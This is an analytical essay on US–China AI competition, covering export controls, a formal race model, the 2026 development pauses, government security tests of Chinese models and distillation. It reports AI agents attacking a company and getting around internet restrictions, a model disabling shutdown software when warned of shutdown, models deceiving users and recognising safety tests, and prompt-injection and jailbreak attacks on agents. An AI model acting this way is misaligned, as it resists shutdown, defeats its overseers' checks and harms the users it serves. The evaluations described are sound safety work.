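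ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the current US lead over China at about six to seven months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Even that lead would be only about as long as the delay Amodei wants, so American developers would use up all of it if they slowed down while China kept its pace.

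### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls because it sells access to its models. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that cheaper Chinese models threaten to take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Newsmax's *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026), an opinion column that supports President Trump's chip sales, adds that export limits may make scarce chips cheaper and easier for a few large American developers to get. That effect is plausible as long as Nvidia has more orders than it can fill.

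A slowdown could help Anthropic too. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the most advanced work, and that an agreed limit on progress could make it harder for others to overtake them. He also mentions the cynical view that Amodei's essay is marketing ahead of a stock market listing.

These interests are a reason to check Anthropic's claims, but they don't make the claims false. Some of the company's proposals would also cost it money. It promised to admit outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did, and slower progress would delay its own products. Companies on the other side also have interests. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, contrasts Anthropic's support for stricter controls with the position of Nvidia, which sells chips, and Microsoft, which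 sells cloud computing abroad.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each developer has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

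A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When enmity is 0, the developer doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the developer considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all the developers know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins, and in equilibrium its safety level is

**s = Δ ÷ e** (up to a maximum of 1)

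where Δ is the leader's margin in capability over the second developer.

Suppose an American developer has a capability of 0.9 and a Chinese one 0.6, and enmity is also 0.6. The margin is 0.3, so the American developer chooses a safety level of 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

The American developer stops at a safety level of 0.5 because the Chinese developer then gains nothing by racing. At that level the American score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the Chinese developer can beat it only by cutting its own safety below 0.2. That would give it at most a 20 percent chance of success, for an expected value of at most 0.2. If it lets the American developer win, it has a 50 percent chance of an outcome it values at 0.4, which also gives an expected value of 0.2.

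If the American developer raised its safety to 0.7, its score would fall to 0.2. The Chinese developer could then win with a safety level just under 0.4, so racing would be worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting the American developer win would be worth only 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the Chinese developer would cut its precautions and race. A developer that is behind has the most reason to skimp on safety when the leader is careful enough to leave it a chance of winning.

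Chip controls can change both the margin and the enmity.

| Case | Margin | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Controls widen the margin, enmity stays the same | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Controls raise both by half | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Controls widen the margin a little and raise enmity by half | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 60% |
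| No controls, and enmity falls by a third | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 25% |

In this model, controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity, so improving relations can do as much for safety as widening the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all developers feel the same enmity. If the two sides differ, the calculation above depends on the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether to race. Safety then depends on how much China would mind an American success, and American fears of China matter mainly through the policies and language they produce.

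A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to Amodei's essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI. These statements show that controls cause resentment, but they don't measure enmity in the model's sense, because a government can be angry about a policy without thinking that an American success would be nearly as bad as a disaster.

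The model also assumes a single race with one winner, in which precautions always slow developers down. A careless developer may instead lose time to accidents. The model leaves out small accidents that could warn developers before a disaster, and governments that could require a minimum level of safety.

### Competition among American developers

A lead over China does not reduce the pressure that American developers put on each other. Suppose a second American developer has a capability of 0.85, just behind the leader's 0.9. The two mind losing to each other less than losing to the Chinese developer, so the enmity between them is only 0.2. Even so, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25. If controls then widened its margin over the Chinese developer from 0.3 to 0.45, its safety level would not change, because its nearest rival is the other American developer.

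Armstrong and colleagues also find that adding competitors usually increases the danger. If developers know one another's capabilities, and these are spread evenly between zero and a maximum equal to the enmity, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two developers and 83 percent with five.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wanted common laws and industry standards to govern the race between companies in democracies. In September he proposed that the companies coordinate directly, though some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the September proposal and that OpenAI also promised to admit independent evaluators. Evaluators can tell the public whether a company follows its own safety rules, but a rival could still release a better model first.

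### How much of the lead a slowdown would cost

An American slowdown would use up the lead month for month only if China's pace didn't depend on America's, and ChinaTalk argues that it does. Chinese developers distil American models, buy training materials more cheaply a few months after American companies have used them, and adopt methods that others have already tested. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

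ChinaTalk distinguishes between slowing research and delaying releases. If the United States limited how much compute companies could use for research, or their use of AI to automate research, American models would improve more slowly and the country would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. If companies kept up their research but released each model six months later, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the real gap might stay the same or even grow. Delaying releases could therefore allow more testing without reducing the lead much.

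The delay would work less well if Chinese spies could steal models before release. It would also reduce American companies' sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers would gain all the lost revenue.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) considers America's stock of chips its main advantage. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. Extra compute speeds up research less than proportionally. A leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. The American developer could therefore give up much of its research compute and still match the Chinese developer's pace, or stay somewhat faster and use the spare compute for safety and security.

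The leading country could also use its spare chips to run more copies of its models. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States would have 8.5 units left for everything else, 17 times as much as China. On this view, it could slow down and still have an advantage even if the two countries' best models were about equally good.

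Parrack's case depends on export controls more than the argument about months does, because smuggling, rented chips or faster Chinese chipmaking would erode the compute advantage that makes the slowdown possible. It also depends on whether more compute is enough to keep a country secure. Nine times as many AI workers would be a large economic advantage, but they might not protect a country from a rival that developed a decisive new capability first.

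### When the lead becomes the goal

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against a related idea that he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that technological leads are too short to justify this, because the country would give up lasting safeguards for an advantage of a few months. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months.

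He also argues that rules don't slow companies down much, because clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that deregulation doesn't improve security. When countries use each other's progress as a reason to relax their own rules, they all become less safe.

Abiri argues mainly against deregulation. Amodei wants both chip controls and regulation, so he could agree with much of Abiri's argument. But a short-lived lead is a problem for him too, because it would leave developers little time for safety work. Abiri's figures are weaker evidence that the lead is short-lived, because test scores can understate the real gap.

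His evidence on politics is harder for Amodei to answer. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The ban never became law. OpenAI and Google, which would both save money if they faced fewer rules, also described a race. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and Google described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy decisions.

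Politicians can also accept the case for a lead and reject the case for caution. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said such efforts were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reports. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration still keeps controls on the most advanced chips. The wish to stay ahead of China has thus helped produce chip controls without the slower development they were supposed to make possible.

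Amodei's aims are hard to combine. NDTV quotes his call for democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", but each month of delay by developers can shrink it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead should be in, how large it should be and how long it should last. Without answers, a government cannot tell when the lead is large enough to give some of it up for delay. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

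### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic applied the lead-time argument to itself in February 2026, when it revised its safety policy. It dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and no longer expected to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This condition follows the reasoning of the race model, but a company with close American rivals might never meet it, however far behind China was.

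The limited release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April fits the argument better. The model could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic reports that, before a wider release, the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic would have had less to gain from holding the model back if its rivals had already been selling an equally capable one. However, this account comes from Anthropic, which benefits from the model's reputation.

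The interruptions that followed in the summer were instead responses to incidents with the companies' own AI systems. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around the restrictions on its internet access. It then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August after less severe incidents of its own.

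OpenAI said it paused training because of its agents' behaviour and concerns about its own safeguards, and that it would resume once it was confident that it had added enough protection. It did not say that the United States was far enough ahead of China to make the pauses possible. In his September essay, Amodei treats the American lead as something the slowdown must preserve. He promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing that lead or their commercial advantage.

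The pauses suggest that companies will stop work when their own systems cause trouble, even with strong competitors close behind. According to the race model, OpenAI's narrow lead over another American developer should have discouraged it from pausing. But the model leaves out the burdens and delays that accidents create for the developer. OpenAI had to notify more than 100 organisations of its agents' misbehaviour, and Parrack estimates that failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release delayed it by weeks to months. If more careful development prevents such setbacks, it may slow a company only slightly overall.

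A comfortable lead over China may still have made the pauses easier. A two-week pause uses up only a small part of a lead of six or seven months, and OpenAI's managers may have taken that for granted without mentioning it. The stated reasons for the pauses therefore don't show whether the lead mattered. Better evidence would come from comparing how long American companies test their models when a Chinese rival is close and when it is far behind. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, whereas Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. This fits what the theoretical model predicts for a follower, but Chinese companies may also release early because they need customers or investors.

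The pauses also came after the accidents. The lead-time argument requires a company to delay a model that seems to work so it can look for dangers nobody has yet seen, which is more demanding than stopping to repair a failure.

### Controls and an agreement with China

If China slowed down too, American developers could take more time without using up their lead. Anthropic argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. An American government with far more compute can offer China access to chips in return for safeguards, and China gains more from that offer if it cannot make enough chips itself.

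A large lead can also make agreement harder. If both countries slowed down equally, the gap would remain, and China would in effect be agreeing to stay behind. Chinese leaders might prefer to wait until Huawei catches up. In a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats, though the study did not cover political leaders.

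So far, controls and hostile language have not stopped the two governments from talking. Trump met President Xi less than two weeks after Amodei published his essay, and Washington then announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The two presidents met again days after BIS issued its November rule on remote access. But a channel for reporting incidents is a much smaller commitment than a joint slowdown.

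The Institute for Progress recommends that the governments also use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to begin preparing ways to verify compliance. It notes that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

Chip controls could help most directly with verification. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international AI agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, together with a Secure Chips Agreement. Only countries whose AI regulation the agency had certified could import advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a register, and inspectors would track chips from owner to owner and make random checks.

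To look for secret training runs, inspectors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run, and the inspectors would not need to see what it was calculating. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control in this way than nuclear materials, because many steps in chipmaking involve only one to three companies, while each sensitive nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He expects the necessary institutions to take years or decades to build.

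The scheme rewards China with access to chips for accepting safeguards, instead of punishing it for being a rival. But this works only if China wants the chips and Washington is willing to sell them. Beijing kept out most of the H200s that BIS had licensed, and Congress is moving to ban sales of better chips. As Huawei makes more of its own chips, access to Nvidia's will become less valuable. Inspectors would also need China's permission to count the Ascend chips that replace them.

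Controls also lead to smuggling, and owners of smuggled chips have more reason to hide them than legal buyers do, which would make an agreement harder to check. If inspectors don't know how many smuggled chips China has, they cannot rule out a large secret training run. Negotiators could offer an amnesty to owners who register smuggled chips, though that would reward buyers who broke the rules.

Inspection has a further risk in the race model, because developers can become less careful when they know their rivals' capabilities. With two developers, and capabilities spread as in the earlier example, the average chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither knows its own or the other's capability, and 67 percent if each knows both. An exact count of each side's chips would therefore be dangerous without an enforceable agreement. Armstrong and colleagues point out that developers who coordinate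 could agree to take more precautions than in an ordinary race, and inspectors would need the same count to enforce that agreement.

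## How secure the models are: tests of Chinese systems and protection of American ones

If a lead in compute gives American developers time for safety work, a shortage of compute might leave Chinese developers with less time for it. Consistent with that, American government tests in 2025 found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse than American ones. But the gap has several other possible causes, and in 2026 a Chinese company under stricter American restrictions than DeepSeek did better in similar tests. The controls may even increase American spending on security, because a Chinese developer that lacks chips has more reason to copy a finished American model.

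### What safety costs in chips

Making a model safer takes compute and staff. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, attack it before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and monitor it in use with classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. A developer with idle chips loses little by using them for this work, but one with customers waiting loses sales or the chance to train a better model.

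Some of this work is cheap. DeepSeek reported using 5,000 chip-hours for all of V3's post-training, the stage in which developers normally teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Tripling that stage would have added $20,000, or 0.4 percent, to the cost of the final training run. That cost leaves out failed trials and salaries, and developers now use far more compute in post-training. Still, it suggests that a shortage of chips would not by itself stop a company from teaching a model to refuse such requests.

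Monitoring takes more compute than safety training because it grows with use. If a classifier needs a tenth as much compute as the model it watches, a company whose 10,000 chips are all busy serving customers has to move about 900 of them to monitoring. A developer short of compute would therefore probably cut monitoring before it cut safety training.

To confirm that chip scarcity leads developers to cut back on safety, researchers would need to show that a developer gave safety a smaller share of its compute and staff as chips became scarcer, while a similar developer with plenty of chips did not. Most public evidence comes from tests of finished models, which measure how a model behaves but not how much compute and staff its developer gave to safety.

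### The 2025 tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. (The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.)

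One set of tests covered the hijacking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can turn an agent against its user by hiding instructions in a message or web page that the agent will read. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. DeepSeek's V3.1 sent the phishing emails in 48 percent of cases and GPT-5 in none, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*.

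CAISI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI measured these very large gaps in the models themselves, not in DeepSeek's own service. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* notes that CAISI ran the models on downloaded weights. It therefore did not test any filters DeepSeek adds for its customers, and the results apply best to companies that host the models themselves.

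### Chinese models in 2026

CAISI's next test of a DeepSeek model covered capability and cost but not security. CAISI (2026) put V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of three to six months in reasoning.

In July 2026, CAISI tested the security of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. A program that searched for new attacks appeared to need more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, though fewer than against closed American ones. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. Known jailbreaks had little effect on its refusals and often made its answers less detailed.

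GLM-5.2 did much worse when the purpose was stated less openly. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also failed to stop it from attempting offensive operations.

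Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was nearly as good at attacking software as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular, a security research firm, also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's offensive tasks.

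Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the company held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. But Z.ai then released the model with safeguards that outsiders could easily defeat.

Chinese testers have begun to publish results too. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. It found the model safer than earlier versions of V4 in several respects, including scenarios involving blackmail. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun took no money, free compute or special access from DeepSeek.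 Fangcun does have an interest in demand for safety testing, since it plans products in the field.

All such results may make the models, Chinese or American, look safer than they are, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models.

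Plentiful compute has not prevented problems at American developers either. Reuters counted at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions, but it found no evidence that any had escaped its operators' control. Agents at American companies did escape in 2026. The difference partly reflects how many agents each company runs and how much it discloses, but the best-documented escapes happened at companies with some of the world's largest supplies of chips.

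### Other explanations for the gap

The age of the models explains little of the 2025 result. R1-0528 came out in the same month as Opus 4, and V3.1 about two weeks after GPT-5. But American companies had been selling agents to large businesses for longer and had more experience with attacks on those agents. Z.ai's later success against known hijacking attacks suggests that a Chinese developer can catch up on this problem while the controls are in force, although known attacks are the easiest to train against.

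Open weights probably matter more. In its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters in place and the Chinese models without any, as they would be if a user downloaded them. Some of the gap therefore comes from how companies release their models. Comparing the Chinese models only with gpt-oss would be fairer, because OpenAI published that model's weights too.

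Publishing the weights also gives a developer less reason to invest in refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House panel on China, says users can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. But Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, points out in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that outside researchers can examine an open-weight model much more closely than a closed one.

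Chip controls could weaken safeguards even if no developer cut its safety budget. A company that publishes its model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, and a shortage of chips may be part of its reason for publishing them.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well but did nothing to stop exploit building. Commercial priorities could explain this difference, if the company chose to protect its customers first. Hijacking hurts the customer who is paying for the agent, so a company that sells agents to businesses has good reason to prevent it, while the victim of an exploit is usually a stranger. A general shortage of compute would not obviously produce the same difference.

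Chinese regulation encourages developers to work on things other than security. According to SemiAnalysis, Beijing's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess or publish the risks of a model's capabilities. Chinese regulators also care about political content. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The absolute rates were low. In one set of questions, V3.1 repeated these narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones. Some of this may come from the training text, but if DeepSeek trained its models to follow official views, it could also have trained them to refuse malicious requests.

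The evaluators also have interests. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, used CAISI's 2025 results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The government described the evaluation as a comparison with "adversary AI". These interests could influence which tests CAISI runs and which results officials publicise. CAISI has still reported results that favour Chinese companies, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and V4-Pro's lower cost than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

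### Developers with more chips and with fewer

CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it evaluated, including those from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Z.ai is on the Entity List, while DeepSeek and Moonshot were not at the time of the test. This is the clearest contrast available, and it is evidence against the idea that scarce chips lead directly to weak safeguards. If they did, Chinese developers with better access to chips should do better in tests.

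This is weak evidence, because it rests on a few companies and a listing does not show how much compute a company has. Z.ai could have rented chips abroad until November 2026, and it can buy Huawei's chips. It may also have had more to spend on staff, because it raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Still, the contrast counts against any simple rule that the most restricted company will be the least careful.

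Chip supply does not seem to determine what developers publish about safety either. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released since 2021 by nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which have far more chips than DeepSeek. Only 31 releases, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result for that model, and only nine had one by the day of launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a leading text model that covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Publishing a test result takes almost no compute, so a chip shortage can't explain why companies that ran tests kept the results private.

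For the 3.6 percent figure, SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model separately and did not apply a main model's result to its variants, which lowers the percentage for companies that release many variants. It gave no comparable figure for American developers. It also warned against using the numbers to rank companies, as Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains. Some companies may test in private. DeepSeek says it evaluates safety, attacks its own models to find weaknesses and has internal systems for managing risk, but SemiAnalysis did not count general statements like these as results.

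Chinese officials recognise the dangers that such tests look for. On 14 September 2026 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a new version of its AI safety framework. It warns that models may acquire resources without permission, deceive evaluators and hide their capabilities. The framework places no additional duties on developers as their models become more capable, so they can ignore the warning without breaking any of its rules.

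The November 2026 rule on remote access could provide a better test of the scarcity argument. Some Chinese developers will probably lose access to chips they rent abroad in 2027, while others that rely on chips in China will not. If researchers tested successive models from both groups in the same configuration, they could see whether safeguards weakened more in the first group. They would learn more if the developers disclosed how many chips and engineers they assigned to safety.

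### Copying American models

Claude runs on chips available to Anthropic. A Chinese developer that trains its own model on Claude's answers gets some of the benefit of those chips without importing any. This is one reason export controls may make distillation more attractive.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Later that year it accused seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table gives Anthropic's counts for four of them, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

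| Developer | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens of output, the total would be 151 billion tokens, worth about $3.8 million at the launch price of Claude Opus 4.6. That many tokens is less than half a percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. But Anthropic says Alibaba's operators made Claude reveal its reasoning, which is much more useful for training than ordinary text.

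OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September, saying it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Anonymous sources later claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data that would let outsiders check these accusations. The House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers harvested American models' outputs through fraudulent accounts, but part of their report is classified.

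Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba did not respond when the state-run Global Times asked about the claims. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who says that distillation is common throughout the industry and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later included SenseTime in its list of offenders. Tian is right that the technique is common, since developers regularly distil their own large models into smaller ones, but he does not address the American complaint, which is about secret accounts and broken terms of service.

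Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in the accusations, which support their case for tighter controls and cast doubt on cheaper rivals. The numbers also fit poorly with the idea that a shortage of compute is the main cause. By Anthropic's count, the largest campaign came from Alibaba, one of the Chinese companies with the most compute, and the smallest of the four totals was that of Z.ai, which is on the Entity List. Distillation saves money and time for any developer that is behind, so the controls probably add to an incentive that would exist anyway.

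### Protecting answers and protecting weights

Anthropic has responded with new security measures, which it says cut distillation by 90 to 99 percent. It also says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the measures led Anthropic to turn away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and that some honest developers had to update their software. These figures all come from Anthropic, which admits that it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences.

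One company's defences can shift the problem to another company. According to IBTimes UK's account of the anonymous claims, the Chinese laboratories turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its security, because OpenAI's defences were looser. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up on Fable 5 when the safeguards degraded its results, and switched to an older Claude model and another laboratory's model. A developer that considers only its own losses will spend less on protection than would be best for the American industry as a whole.

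Distillation copies some of a model's abilities, but someone who steals the weights gets the entire model. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) grades defences against such theft on five levels. Defences at level 1 can stop amateurs, those at level 3 can stop criminal gangs and many insiders, and those at level 5 could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic strengthened its protection in May 2025 but was still well short of level 5, since it said that its standard covered most attackers but not states that specifically targeted the company.

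Export controls both raise and lower the value of stolen model weights. Stealing a model saves the whole cost of training it, which is worth more to a country short of compute, but the thief still needs chips to run it. Chip controls and weight security therefore support each other, and the Diffusion Rule would have linked the two for data centres abroad. However, even a thief with only enough chips to run a few copies could do serious damage with a model that can find software flaws by itself.

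### Who spends more and who spends less

The controls probably lead American developers of closed models to spend more on security, and the best direct evidence is Anthropic's refusal of paid traffic. Nobody can say how much of the spending the controls caused. Most of it protects the developers' own products, but some may also help the public, since classifiers that detect suspicious accounts can catch criminals as well as competitors. The new spending can also displace safety work at the same company, because engineers working to stop distillation aren't testing whether the next model follows its instructions.

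There is no good evidence so far that a shortage of chips has led Chinese developers to do less safety training. The argument that scarcity displaces safety work is strongest for monitoring, which constantly uses chips that could serve customers, and which a developer cannot do at all when other people run its model. Chinese developers that publish their weights also have little reason to pay for protection against theft, except before release. If they begin to keep their best models closed, they will have a reason to buy the same protection as their American rivals, and will need chips to run it.
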